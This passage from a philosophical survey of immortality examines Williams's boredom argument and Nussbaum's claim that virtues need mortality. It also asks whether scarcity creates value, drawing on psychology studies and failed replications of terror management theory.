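| Bored with one thing | After seven hours Ana can't look at her translation, but she enjoys it again the next day | After fifty years of collecting coins, Ana has finished with coins |
| Bored with everything | Nothing appeals to her one wet Sunday, and by Monday she has recovered | Nothing could ever interest her again, and she is right about this |

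Only the last of these would make an endless life intolerable. This helps Williams answer another of Fischer's objections. Williams wrote that an immortal would need something that made boredom "unthinkable", and Fischer asked why, since mortals are often bored and still have lives worth living. Gorman replies that Williams was worried about a single crisis from which Ana could not recover, not about ordinary boredom.

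Greene thinks that medicine could prevent boredom. Doctors already treat depression by changing the state of the brain, and nobody supposes that the patient becomes someone else. To rule out a similar treatment for boredom, Williams would have to say that actually becoming bored is essential to Ana's character. That is hard to believe, and people differ too much for it to be true of everyone. Greene describes someone who walks at dawn, gardens, and drinks a glass of wine at sunset, and who might be content to do so every day.

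Williams could reply that the treatment would only hide the problem. He described Elina's boredom as "almost perceptual in character", a reaction to how little her surroundings still offered her. If she saw her situation correctly, a pill might just stop her from seeing it. But on Gorman's account, what a thing offers Ana depends partly on her capacity to engage with it. A drug that made her feel interested in blank paper would deceive her, but one that sharpened her hearing, so that she noticed things in a sonata that she had always missed, would give her something new to care about.

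### Forgetting as a remedy

Greene's main reply to Williams is that repetition bores a person only if she remembers it. If Ana has forgotten an earlier visit to a restaurant, the same meal at the same table can be as exciting as it was the first time. Williams imagined immortals who learned nothing and forgot nothing, but Greene sees no reason why living longer would improve a person's memory. On plausible assumptions, remembering everything for ever would require an infinitely large brain.

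Suppose Ana has only forty pursuits, each takes ten years, and her memories last two hundred years. She goes through all forty in order and then starts again. At any time she remembers the last twenty, and she comes back to each one nearly two hundred years after forgetting it. She could go on like this forever, and every pursuit would seem new to her.

Williams considered a life in which memory is wiped between stages, and rejected it because the person's present aims would have no connection with the next stage. Greene proposes that memories should instead fade gradually, as they do now. Ana would always remember the recent past, and the person she was then would have remembered a time before that, so a continuous chain of memories would connect her with her first years.

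Gorman raises two difficulties. Memory is selective, and the things that once absorbed a person may be the last she forgets. An intelligent immortal would also work out that she had probably done it all before. After ten thousand years, Ana could calculate that she was starting on glassmaking for the twenty-fifth or twenty-sixth time. Some people would find this futile and others wouldn't care, so Gorman thinks it depends on the person whether an endless life would be tolerable.

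The remedy also has a drawback, as Greene acknowledges. Someone with such a memory would eventually forget the details of how she now lives and the people she now cares about. Ana would keep her capacity for friendship but forget Ben. She would need a limited memory, rather than a limited life, to go on caring about things.

### Getting what one wants and losing what one has

Mitchell-Yellin thinks the debate has paid too much attention to desires. Once someone has a watch, it makes sense for them to stop wanting it but not to stop valuing it, because valuing the watch includes being glad to have it, minding when it gets scratched and wanting to look after it. Getting a thing ends the desire for it, but the feelings and activities involved in valuing it usually begin then. Ana's friendship with Ben gives her reasons to see him, and seeing him doesn't use them up.

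The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun argues that a thing may remain as valuable as ever while people run out of ways to respond to its value. Mitchell-Yellin counters with the examples of lifelong baseball fans and a woman in her eighties who holds her dying husband's hand after more than sixty years of marriage. He admits that mortal lives may be poor evidence about immortal ones. He adds that a person can go on valuing something without showing it. For example, a father too busy putting his children to bed to mind a scratch on his watch will still dig through the recycling to save it.

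On this view, an immortal has more to fear from changes in the world than from boredom. Buildings, landscapes, careers and people disappear, and Mitchell-Yellin argues that nobody can value what no longer exists, since nobody can protect it or follow how it is doing. That conclusion is too strong, because if Ben died, Ana might still treat his wishes as reasons and keep a promise to him. But she could no longer spend an afternoon with him, and over thousands of years such losses would accumulate. If Mitchell-Yellin is right, an endless life threatens what people value because it contains so much loss. Hägglund objects to eternal life for the opposite reason, that nothing in it is ever lost.

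Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, finds the beginnings of this worry in Williams, who briefly considered an immortal of fixed character who kept meeting unfamiliar events. Williams concluded that these events would have to happen "without really affecting her", since otherwise they would change her. Behrendt compares such a person to someone who complains as she gets older that shops, manners and music are getting worse. Unlike a bored person, who withdraws because she has used up what she cared about, this person withdraws to protect what she still cares about, and so cuts herself off from a world in which she could have pursued it.

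### What imagination can settle

Thomas Nagel wrote that he could not imagine becoming bored with life, and wondered whether Williams was more easily bored than he was. Greene reports this along with A. W. Moore's view that the side a person takes reflects her temperament more than her evidence. Altshuler's *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability* (2015) also traces the dispute partly to temperament, and partly to the two sides using "desire" in different senses. Larry Temkin mentions that Derek Parfit never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro*, but that example covers only decades, not an endless life. Mikel Burley's *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) argues that neither side has firm grounds, and Burley suspects that the question itself may not yet be coherent.

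These doubts count against Williams more than against his critics, because he claimed that boredom was inevitable and they need only show that it isn't. They also count against anyone who is confident of being an exception. Gorman imagines being offered an elixir whose effect can't be undone. Suppose that a mortal life is worth 100, an endless interesting life is infinitely good, and an endless boring life is infinitely bad. If both endless lives are possible, the expected value of drinking is an infinite gain minus an infinite loss, which is undefined however small the risk of boredom. Gorman concludes that one should be very cautious. The difficulty disappears if Ana can stop taking the elixir, as Elina did, because she would then risk only a finite period of boredom.

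## Could a being that cannot be harmed be brave, generous or loving?

An endless life might lack much of what people admire in each other, even if it never grew dull. In "Mortal Immortals", an essay on Lucretius that became a chapter of *The Therapy of Desire* in 1994, Martha Nussbaum argued that courage, generosity, justice and moderation belong to creatures who have needs and can die. If she was right, an immortal person might be busy and cheerful forever but could not be brave.

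### The gods as a test case

Lucretius compared life to a banquet, which has a structure in time and a fitting end. Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, explains how Nussbaum developed the comparison. She held that people's sense of value formed within lives that end and cannot be separated from them, and that removing every limit, mortality in particular, would bring about "the death of value as we know it".

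Nussbaum described courage as a way of acting and reacting in the face of death, and moderation as the way a creature manages its appetites when excess can make it ill and eventually kill it. Justice and generosity deal with things like food, which people need to live. Family ties rest on need too, since children need parents to survive and grow. She expected that if people did not need each other in this way, their relationships would become more and more optional and playful, like those of the gods in Homer.

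Several scenes in the *Iliad* fit her description. Apollo refuses to fight Poseidon over the Trojan War because he thinks it senseless for gods to fight over mortals, who flourish and wither like leaves. Hephaestus urges his mother to make peace with Zeus because a quarrel about mortals would spoil the gods' dinner. For the Trojans, the same war decides whether their children live. In *Wounded Heroes*, McCoy (2013) similarly argues that human wounds in the poem, unlike those of the gods, strengthen the ties within a community, and that human limits allow a life to have a direction that a god's life lacks.

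But Homer's gods can feel pain, so they are an imperfect test. The mortal Diomedes stabs Aphrodite near the wrist while she is carrying her son Aeneas off the battlefield, and she shrieks and drops him. Her mother soon heals the wound. We can easily imagine a braver Aphrodite who held on to her son despite the pain, and if it makes sense to blame an immortal for dropping him, it also makes sense to praise one who didn't.

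Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, imagined gods without even this weakness. He thought it would be ridiculous to picture them making contracts and returning deposits. They have no dangers to face, nobody to give to and no money to give, and praising them for resisting bad desires would be an insult, since they have none. He concluded that their activity is contemplation, and he took them to be the happiest of all beings. His gods lack mortality, danger, property and bad desires, so their example can't show which of these the virtues depend on.

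Ana could be immortal in two different ways. She might be unable to die but still able to feel pain, run out of money or lose her friends. Or she might live among ordinary people, but with nothing able to injure her, cause her pain or leave her in need.

### Courage

Fischer answers Nussbaum by listing things besides death that people need courage to face, such as terrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin and separation from those they love. The first Ana could face all of them. Nussbaum had already considered pain and, according to Bierson's *And All Shall Be Changed*, allowed the Greek gods at most a "pale simulacrum" of courage towards it. That description fits gods whose wounds heal in minutes, but not Ana. If she goes down a flooded mine to look for Ben and the tunnel collapses behind her, she may lie there, cold and hungry, for ten thousand years, whereas a mortal rescuer would die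 after a few days of suffering.

Rebello (2019), in *Living in the Shadow of Death*, quotes a further argument by Andrew Stark, against the view that the highest courage is dying for a cause. People who give their lives for something must value it more than their own lives, so they would find its loss worse than death. Facing that loss could take even more courage than dying, and an immortal could lose such things too.

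The second Ana can walk into a burning house and fetch Ben's daughter without feeling the heat. The girl is as safe as if a firefighter had carried her out, and Ben has good reason to be grateful, but Ana hasn't been brave. If she had believed the fire could hurt her, she would have been brave, because courage depends on the danger a person believes she is in. So actual vulnerability matters to courage only because people usually know about it.

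She may also be afraid for someone else. If Ben is unconscious and Ana must decide whether surgeons should attempt an operation that could cure or kill him, she will need some steadiness to decide well, even though her own body cannot be harmed. Some people would call this courage, and others something close to it.

### Generosity

Generosity seems to depend on having little. In Luke's Gospel, a poor widow who gives two small coins gives more than the rich do, because they are all she has. Bierson concludes that the wealthier a person is, the more she has to give to count as generous. An "infinitillionaire", someone with infinite wealth, could never be financially generous because no gift would be a sacrifice. If Ana has ten pounds and gives Ben one, she loses a tenth of her money. If she has a thousand pounds, she loses a thousandth. If she has infinitely many, she can give him half of them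 and still have as many as she started with.

Aristotle agreed that generosity is relative to what the giver has, but denied that it has to hurt. He thought someone who gives with pain isn't generous, because she would rather have the money than do the fine thing. On his account, a generous person gives gladly to the right people, in the right amounts and at the right time. Ana could do all this with an infinite fortune. She could notice that Ben is behind with his rent, offer to help before he has to ask, and do it in a way that doesn't embarrass him.

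Praising her for it is still a little odd, but if she refused, people would think her meaner than an ordinary miser, who at least has something to lose. So a giver who loses nothing by giving earns little praise for it but deserves a lot of blame for refusing. This suggests that we call people generous both to describe their concern for others, however much they have, and to credit them for what they gave up, which depends on how much they had.

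A person can also give things other than money. If Ana has infinite wealth but only one free afternoon this week, spending it on Ben's tax return may be a sacrifice. That could be true even if she will live forever, because she would still have only one free afternoon this week.

### Justice

David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), gave the classic argument that justice depends on scarcity. He thought that if nature supplied everyone with all they could want, nobody would have invented property, just as nobody divides up the air. If food were so short that most people would die whatever they did, they would stop respecting property. Rules of justice are useful between these extremes, in what later philosophers call moderate scarcity.

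Hume's condition concerns goods, so it doesn't require anyone to die. For example, two immortals may both want the only house with a sea view. Rebello likewise argues against Nussbaum that justice and generosity need only a shortage of what makes life worthwhile. Fischer adds that even people guaranteed to stay alive may need a just distribution to have a decent standard of living.

Nussbaum's stronger argument was that people take justice seriously because they need what it distributes "for life itself", and that without this need justice would matter less or even become pointless. Bierson illustrates this by comparing cheating in a game with the oppression of the world's poor. Much injustice is terrible because it kills, but a person who could go hungry for centuries without dying would have at least as strong a claim to food as someone who would starve in two months.

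Another passage in Hume is more troubling for the Ana whom nothing can hurt. He imagined rational creatures living among human beings but too weak ever to resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people ought to treat such creatures gently but would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. Among ordinary people, this Ana would be in the position Hume gave to human beings. She would have nothing to gain from rules that protect her, so on his view she would owe Ben kindness but not justice.

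If Ana borrowed Ben's bicycle and sold it, most people would agree that she had wronged him, even if he could do nothing about it. Hume's account explains why people who need each other's restraint would invent rules of property, but it doesn't follow that only those people can have a reason to follow the rules.

Bierson uses Thomas Aquinas's distinction between sharing out a community's goods and dealing fairly with particular people. Keeping a promise is an example of the second, and it doesn't require anything to be scarce. Mortality does raise the stakes, as in Philippa Foot's example of parents who rely on someone's promise to look after their children if they die. Immortal parents wouldn't need that promise, but they might still want to be sure that a friend would meet their daughter at the station.

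### Virtues that need no shortage

Other virtues presuppose even less.

| Virtue | What it presupposes | If Ana cannot die but can suffer | If nothing can hurt Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Appetites that can go too far | She can drink until she is sick | Drink does her no harm, but she can finish a bottle she was meant to share |
| Patience | Something tiresome to put up with | Waiting uses up no limited time, but toothache is as hard to bear as ever | If nothing annoys her, she has nothing to be patient about |
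| Loyalty | Some reason to abandon a person or cause | Standing by Ben may lose her other friends | More amusing company may tempt her away |
| Honesty | Someone who might believe something false | She may have to admit a mistake and feel ashamed | She can still deceive Ben or tell him the truth |

Patience is the clearest case of a virtue that would disappear without suffering. Bierson quotes the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, who thought there could be "no scope for patience" in heaven because there is no more sorrow there. Butler suggested that people in heaven might still need the frame of mind that patience had formed in them, but Bierson complains that nobody can say what that frame of mind would be.

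Honesty also depends on a limit, but it is a limit on what the listener knows. Ana can mislead Ben, whether or not she is mortal, because he doesn't know everything. Lying might even tempt her more if she could not suffer for it, so her honesty would be better evidence of her character than the honesty of someone who fears getting caught. Loyalty only requires that she sometimes want something that would take her away from Ben, and she can want things without being in danger of harm.

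### What Nussbaum gave up

Nussbaum had not always tied courage to death so closely. In *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*, she wrote that there is no courage without the risk of death "or of serious damage". She returned to something like this wider condition in "The Damage of Death" (2013). Rebello reports that she conceded in that essay that one can imagine an immortal struggling against pain, weakness, poverty, injustice, athletic injury and other people's bad conduct, and that these are "limit enough to give the virtues their point".

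Soifer (2017), reviewing *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, which contains Nussbaum's essay, describes the essay as an overview and update of Nussbaum's earlier work that includes a critique of "a younger Martha". Nussbaum also rejected Bernard Williams's claim that endless life would have to be tedious. In 1994 she said that people pursue many activities intensely because they know they can't choose them indefinitely many times. In a later passage that Rebello quotes, she thought that people who weren't always racing against the clock would probably find more meaning in each thing they did, and would also get more sleep.

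She still held that a life is structured like a story, that this structure adds to the life's value, and that death can spoil it by cutting the story short. According to a review of the same volume in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she concluded that most deaths are bad for people because they interrupt projects those people cherish. This is a reason to regret a death, but it doesn't support the claim that the projects would be worthless without one.

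Nussbaum's remaining doubts concern what an immortal's world would be like. Soifer lists three situations Nussbaum considered: living on while everyone else ages, a rich few living for ever by making use of the poor, and everyone living for ever. Nussbaum feared that the last might be insupportable and damage relations between generations, including having and raising children. In a lecture summary for *Chicago's Best Ideas*, she calls her 1994 argument flawed and prefers one of Lucretius's, which she says applies to very long lives as well as endless ones. She had already found merit in one of his arguments, that a world with births but no deaths would become too crowded to live in.

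Immortals who stopped having children would avoid overcrowding but would have no children to raise. Losing the love between parent and child would be serious, but they would still be able to love in other ways.

The revised view helps only the first Ana. Every limit on Nussbaum's new list is something that can go badly for the person herself, so the concession leaves open whether someone with none of these limits could have the virtues.

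### Having a virtue without needing it

Bierson thinks Nussbaum's original argument shows at most that the Greek gods never act courageously. A retired soldier doesn't stop being brave when she moves to a quiet village, and even a person who never meets danger is brave if she would do the right thing in danger. Similarly, a god might be brave if he would have risked his life had he been mortal.

The soldier's past explains why people would expect her to stand firm, and a god who had never been in danger would have no such past. Aristotle held that people become brave by doing brave things. If he was right, Ana could become invulnerable at forty-two and keep the courage she already had, but a being who had always been invulnerable could not have acquired any. Bierson notes that this would save Nussbaum's conclusion about the gods, but the conclusion would not apply to people who developed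 their courage on earth before going to heaven.

Ana's courage might not last, however. Once she has gone a million years without facing a threat, it is hard to see what would make it true that she would still go into a burning house if she could feel the flames. Greene's immortals forget their distant past, and an unused disposition may fade as an unused language does.

Bierson also asks why a god should care whether he has courage he will never need. Calling such a god a coward means saying that he would behave badly if he were a completely different sort of being, which Bierson compares to criticising a modern person for being unable to hunt with a spear. The comparison works for courage in the narrow sense, but less well for the concern that makes people brave. A man who would leave his friends to drown may also fail to visit them when they are ill, and they could reasonably mind that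 even if none of them was ever going to drown.

Bierson answers that virtues also affect what people enjoy. When someone gets a promotion, a generous friend is pleased and an envious friend turns bitter. Bierson is writing about the Christian hope of resurrection, and argues that virtue would matter in a resurrected life because vicious people could not enjoy a perfect world. People would need temperance, for example, to enjoy any pleasure for eternity.

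This suits generosity well, since an infinitely rich Ana can be delighted that Ben's luck has changed without having sacrificed anything. It is harder to apply to courage. Bierson says that people will need courage to enjoy the full presence of God, but only people who expect to be in that presence have this reason to value courage.

### An immortal helper among mortals

Someone who cannot be harmed may still live among people who can suffer and die. Greene argues that time would be scarce even for the immortals he imagines who devote themselves to helping mortals. If two patients are dying tonight in different hospitals, Ana, an immortal, can sit with only one. Although she has endless nights ahead, the patients will not live past this one, so she has to decide quickly who needs her more, and she will never be able to make it up to the other.

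Philosophers who think that death gives life its value accept that mortal lives are valuable. Greene infers that immortals who improved those lives would be right to think that their work mattered. Hägglund argues that concern is possible only where something can go wrong, but this would hardly count against immortals who worked in a hospital, since things can go wrong for their mortal patients.

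An Ana who will live for ever has as many afternoons left after each visit as before, just as Bierson's infinitely rich donor has as much money after each gift, so a critic could reply that such care involves no sacrifice. But if she can suffer, an afternoon in a hot ward with a frightened, bad-tempered patient is as tiring for her as for anyone else, whereas an Ana whom nothing can hurt sacrifices nothing by helping.

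Even then, the objection rests on a confusion between caring and evidence of caring. If Ana crosses town in a storm to see Ben, he learns more about how much he matters to her than if she had been passing his door. But he wouldn't think her a worse friend because she enjoyed his company and had nothing better to do. Someone who could never give anything up would find it harder to prove that she cared, but she could still remember what Ben was worried about last week and ask him how it turned out.

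Homer describes an immortal who does suffer because she cares about someone. The sea goddess Thetis has a mortal son, Achilles, and she knows that he will die soon after he kills Hector. She weeps among the sea nymphs because she will never welcome him home again. When he insists on fighting anyway, she gets him armour from Hephaestus. She can't die or run out of time, but she will go on existing without him, and her grief may never end.

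It would be strange to deny that Thetis loves Achilles just because her own life isn't at stake. It is less clear that she cannot be harmed. Fischer imagines a woman whose daughter dies while trekking in the Himalayas. He thinks the death is bad for the mother from that moment, even if she dies of a heart attack five minutes later without having heard the news. If he is right, a person can be harmed through someone else without feeling anything. Ana would then be vulnerable as long as she loved people who could be harmed, however safe her own body was.

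So Ben's death could not be a misfortune for a being who really could not be harmed. In *Compassion*, Nussbaum traces the old tradition of admiring such people to Socrates, who said that a good person cannot be harmed, and to the Stoics, who thought that only one's own reason and will really mattered. The Stoics rejected compassion because they thought it rested on false beliefs about the value of things like health and safety, but they thought a wise person would have courage and justice.

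A Stoic sage could help Ben competently, tell him the truth and keep every promise to him, but many people would want more than this from a friend. If Ana sat with Ben through his last illness and then felt no worse off for losing him, he would have been lucky to have her there, but it would be natural to doubt that she had loved him. If that doubt is justified, love requires the ability to lose something. This need not be one's own life, since Thetis is immortal and can still lose her son.

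The philosopher Ward Jones argued that nobody could love an immortal who was truly invulnerable. According to Rebello, Jones thinks that love consists largely in concern for how someone fares, and that people are deeply vulnerable to harm because they can die. Rebello replies that someone who could not die might still be harmed, and that those who loved her would have more to worry about, because her misfortunes might never end.

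That doesn't help if nothing at all can harm her. Ben would never have to worry about the second Ana, protect her or nurse her. But concern is only part of love. He could still look forward to seeing her, want to know what she thought of a book, and be grateful for her. Many religious believers say they love a God whom nothing can harm, and Jones would have to say they are mistaken about what they feel.

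## Does scarcity create value, or only make people notice it?

If nothing could ever harm Ana, Ben might still love her, but he might also take her for granted. People tend to appreciate a friend, a city or their own health most when they are about to lose it. Philosophers who think valuing requires a limited life can take this as a sign that the limit makes things matter. The rival view is that these things mattered all along and the threat of loss only made people pay attention. If so, good things would be just as good in an endless life, though people might be careless about them.

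### Price and worth

Adam Smith pointed out in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use and buys a great deal. Nineteenth-century economists solved the puzzle by distinguishing the value of a whole supply to someone from the value of one more unit. Water is cheap because most buyers already have enough to drink.

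Suppose Ana's first afternoon with Ben in any month is worth 10 to her, the second 6, the third 3 and the fourth 1, and after that she would be just as happy alone.

| Afternoons with Ben this month | What they are worth together | What one more would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 19 | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |

If she can see him only once, she would give up something worth almost 6 to see him again. If she can see him four times, she would give up nothing for a fifth visit, although she now benefits most from his company. How much she would give up for another visit depends on how few she has, so an immortal who would give up nothing for one more afternoon might still have very good afternoons.

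Hägglund and Scheffler do not make this mistake, since they are writing about valuing, not price. They could ask why the first afternoon is worth 10 to Ana at all. But the obvious answers, such as that Ben is funny and knows her well, are equally true whether the month has four afternoons or one.

People often treat price and worth as the same thing. In *The Scarcity Bias* (2009), Mittone and Savadori had 180 students value the same good. It was plentiful for one group, but there was not enough for two people in the other. Students valued it more merely because it was scarce. In an experiment published in 1975 by Stephen Worchel and colleagues, people tasted a biscuit from a jar that held either two or ten. Those given the jar of two wanted more of the biscuits and would have paid more for them, but did not think they tasted better.

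A shortage of money can also make people more consistent about what they will pay. Behavioral Scientist's *What's a Beer Worth* explains that people will usually pay more for a beer from a fancy resort than for the same beer from a grocery. It adds that Anuj Shah, Eldar Shafir and Sendhil Mullainathan did not find this among people on low incomes. Someone who is short of money has to consider what else the price would buy. Scheffler is right, then, that limits teach people to compare, but here they do so without changing what is being compared.

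### Goods that can be plentiful

Abundance does not destroy worth. If it did, nobody would have a reason to make good things plentiful, and a doctor who found a cheap cure for migraine would make painless days worthless by making them common. But Ana, who has migraines three days a week, would be right to want the cure.

Understanding is an even clearer case, because sharing it does not use it up. If Ana explains a line of Georgian verse to Ben, she still understands it, and the line would be no less worth understanding if everyone in town understood it too. Beauty can also be common. The sun has set on the earth more than a trillion times, and that does not make tonight's sunset less beautiful.

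Pleasure is more controversial, because many philosophers doubt that a life of nothing but pleasure would be good. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, and argued that a life outside it would be better. Greene points out that Nozick did not conclude that life in the machine would be worthless, and that philosophers rarely claim that feeling pleasure is worse than feeling nothing.

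People do get used to good things. If Ana lived beside the sea, she might stop looking at it after a few years. Someone who thinks value depends on limits can say that she no longer values the view, and that only a threat of losing it would make her value it again. That may be true of Ana, but visitors who notice what she no longer sees are not wrong to value it.

### Goods that need a shortage

The value of some goods depends on scarcity. The economist Fred Hirsch called goods "positional" when their worth to one person depends on other people not having them. Only one person can be the best translator of Georgian poetry or the first to translate a particular poem, and a prize loses much of its worth if everyone wins it.

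Achievement needs difficulty. If anyone could produce a perfect translation by wishing for one, Ana would deserve no credit for hers. Difficulty often involves a time limit, as in a race, but a proof can be hard to find no matter how much time one has.

The strongest case for scarcity creating value is a last chance. Suppose Ben emigrates tomorrow and Ana spends this afternoon with him. The afternoon is their farewell, which gives it a significance that no ordinary Tuesday together could have. Here scarcity adds significance and doesn't just make them notice what was already there. But an afternoon with a stranger the day before he leaves would mean much less as a farewell, so the significance also depends on the relationship Ana and Ben already have.

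None of these goods requires anyone to die. Immortals could compete for first place, struggle with proofs and say goodbye to friends forever, because options can close permanently even in an endless life. Defenders of the stronger view need goods that only a life with an end can contain, such as giving one's life for someone or making peace with a brother on one's deathbed. These may be great goods, but a person who could never have them could still have most of the others.

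Nick Bostrom asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what would be left if nobody needed anything. He imagines a world in which technology can do everything better than people can. Losing their jobs would be only the start. People would have no practical reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to shop if a machine knew their tastes better than they did. Bostrom thinks that five kinds of value could survive:

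- pleasure;
- the quality of experience, such as taking in beauty or understanding something deeply;
- activities that people do for their own sake;
- purposes that people set themselves, as golfers do when they agree to use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole;
- purposes that come from other people and from shared traditions.

The first three need no shortage. The fourth needs obstacles, but people can make their own. The fifth leaves something that a machine cannot do. For example, if Ben wants a poem that Ana translated herself, a better translation by anyone else will not satisfy him.

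Bostrom accepts that people in such a world would lose much of what gives them purpose now, since little would depend on their efforts. Ana might feel the difference between translating a book that nobody could otherwise read and translating it as a hobby. That is a real loss, but it comes from the end of need, not from immortality. People who lived for ever could still have urgent work to do, and people whose machines did everything could still die.

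### When time seems short

The psychologist Laura Carstensen holds that people's goals change as they come to see less time ahead of them, usually because of age or illness. According to the summary of her theory in *Time's scarcity promotes emotional savoring* (Kurtz, 2022), they become less interested in novelty and achievement and more interested in what is rewarding now, especially the people they are closest to.

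Carstensen tested this with Barbara Fredrickson, Helene Fung and other colleagues by asking people whether they would rather spend a free half-hour with a close relative, a recent acquaintance they might get to know, or the author of a book they had read. Older people tended to choose the relative, and so did younger people who imagined they were about to move far away. When older people imagined a medical advance would give them twenty more years, their preference for the relative disappeared.

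This only partly supports the psychological version of the claim. People's expectations about time affected what they wanted most, but the older people who imagined living longer became more open to strangers and did not stop caring. Twenty extra years is still a limited time, and nobody has been able to put the question to people who really expect to live forever.

In a 2008 experiment, Kurtz recruited students about six weeks before they graduated and asked them to write about college. Some wrote while thinking that they had very little time left, and others while thinking that they had plenty. Two weeks later, the first group reported more appreciation of college and a gain in happiness. They had also taken part in more college activities, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making the Most of It*.

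*Reframing the ordinary* (Layous, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018) gives the wording used in Kurtz's experiment. One version mentioned only 1,200 hours, the other a tenth of a year. A tenth of a year is about 880 hours, so the students who felt short of time had read the larger figure. Kurtz changed only how much time they felt they had. All of them had already said they liked college a great deal, so the experiment could show that an approaching end makes people appreciate something more, but not that it makes them value something they didn't value before.

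Layous and colleagues went further and used an imagined ending. They assigned 139 students, mostly first-year women, either to live for a month as if they were about to move far away or to keep a record of what they did. They measured well-being by combining life satisfaction with positive and negative feelings. Well-being rose by 0.46 standard deviations (*d*) in the first group and 0.21 in the second, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The 0.25 difference between the groups was only just distinguishable from chance.

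The first group was also told to get in touch with special friends and visit favourite places, while the second was told not to change its routine. A month of seeing friends might make students happier whether or not they imagined leaving. In any case, an immortal could do the same exercise.

Having plenty of time can lead people to neglect what they would enjoy. Kurtz describes a study by Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy in cities including Chicago and London, in which visitors had seen more of the main landmarks than residents had. The residents were interested in landmarks, since they went to see them in other cities. A Londoner may value the Tower of London as much as a tourist does and still put off visiting it, as Ana might put off opening her wine.

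A shortage of time doesn't always push people towards the same things. In experiments by Ximena Garcia-Rada and Tami Kim, which Kurtz also describes, couples who felt short of time together preferred the theatre or a fancy restaurant to a film and a takeaway at home, whereas Carstensen's theory would suggest quiet evenings with loved ones. The shortage made them want the time to be special, but what counted as special depended on their tastes.

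### Reminders of death

Apart from Carstensen's work on age, these studies concern the end of something smaller than a life. King, Hicks and Abdelkhalik (2009) studied death itself in *Death, Life, Scarcity, and Value*. They reasoned that if people value scarce things more, a reminder of death should make them value life more, because death makes life scarce.

In one study, 281 students did a word puzzle that contained either words about death, such as "tombstone", or words about pain, such as "headache", and then rated their lives on four scales from 1 to 7. Those who had seen the death words gave higher ratings on all four, with effect sizes (*d*) between 0.27 and 0.48. Their average life satisfaction, for example, was 5.01, compared with 4.46 for those who had seen the pain words. Among another 89 people, the death words made no difference to ratings of toasters, phones and alarm clocks.

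King and colleagues then reversed the test. If people link value with scarcity, making life seem valuable should bring death to mind. Some of 86 adults read that the organs in a human body were worth $45 million, others read that its chemicals were worth $4.50, and the rest read nothing. All then completed word fragments such as "coff_ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". The first group produced an average of 2.30 death-related words, against 1.84 for the second and 1.70 for those who had read nothing. Organ prices might themselves make people think of corpses, but the result was stronger among 133 students who instead wrote about whether human life was meaningful. Those who argued that it was meaningful produced 2.0 death-related words, against 1.2 for the others.

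The first experiment bears on the psychological version and suggests that limits increase valuing. But students who had seen only pain words still rated their lives above the midpoint on every scale. The experiment also gives no support to the normative version. King and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to a mental shortcut in which people treat scarcity as a sign of value. If they are right, the students had not discovered any new reason to value their lives.

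Later findings are mixed. In a preregistered study, *Effects of Mortality Awareness on the Meaning in Life* (Nakai, 2025), 301 Japanese adults answered twenty questions about either their own death or their daily habits. Those asked about death reported more meaning in their lives, scoring 20.96 against 18.96 on a scale from 5 to 35 (*d* = 0.31). The effect appeared only in people with low self-esteem, yet Nakai cites an earlier study in which reminders of death lowered meaning in that group. *Normative support moderates the effect of reminders of death* (Dolan, 2023) describes research in which such reminders also tended to reduce meaning in life among atheists who had read that atheism was common, but not among those who had read that it was rare. Hicks, one of the researchers behind the 2009 experiments, still argues with Yuhui Du in *Meaning in life and the misguided denial of death*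 that awareness of death often makes life more meaningful.

### Do people cling to their values because they will die?

A much larger body of research comes from terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986. They held that people cope with the knowledge of death by believing in a culture whose values will outlast them. If so, a reminder of death should make people defend those values more strongly. In a typical experiment, people write about either their own death or dental pain, do an unrelated task, then rate two essays, one praising their country and one criticising it.

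This would directly support the psychological version, because it would mean that people hold some of their values so firmly partly because they know they will die. Hundreds of experiments seemed to confirm it, with an average effect size of *d* = 0.82 in one analysis. Several teams then tried to repeat the basic result with many more people.

In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories tested more than 2,200 people to see whether thinking about death made them favour an essay that praised their country. About half the laboratories followed advice from the original researchers, and the rest worked out their own procedure. Neither group found this effect. The final version, after exclusions, covers 17 laboratories and 1,550 people.

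The study ran between September 2016 and May 2017, and one of the original researchers had warned against running it then because of the American presidential election. But Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, also did not find the predicted effect among 101 Norwegian students in 2015 or 784 Americans in 2019. Among the Americans, writing about death made almost no difference to patriotism (*d* = 0.01). People who had written about death also said they would share slightly less of an imaginary lottery prize with friends and charities, although Sætrevik and Sjåstad had expected the opposite from the theory. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, combined their own failed replications and found no effect that differed from zero.

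Writing about death makes people think about death for a short while, but that need not change what they value. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 students in 22 laboratories across 11 countries. Students who had written about their own death completed more word fragments with death-related words such as "coffin" than students who had written about dental pain, but only by 0.17 of a word out of a possible six. The effect was strongest with no delay, although terror management researchers had expected it to grow after a pause.

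Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, using several methods to correct for journals' preference for positive results. The methods often gave conflicting results. Chen and colleagues concluded that some of the effects were real but many might be spurious, and advised researchers to plan for a correlation of 0.18 (a *d* of about 0.37). An experiment would need roughly 240 people for a four in five chance of detecting an effect that size. Going by Sætrevik and Sjåstad's figures, the typical study had about 23 people in each of its two groups, giving it only about a one in four chance. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is harsher, and suggests that the review may be "the nail in the coffin" for the theory.

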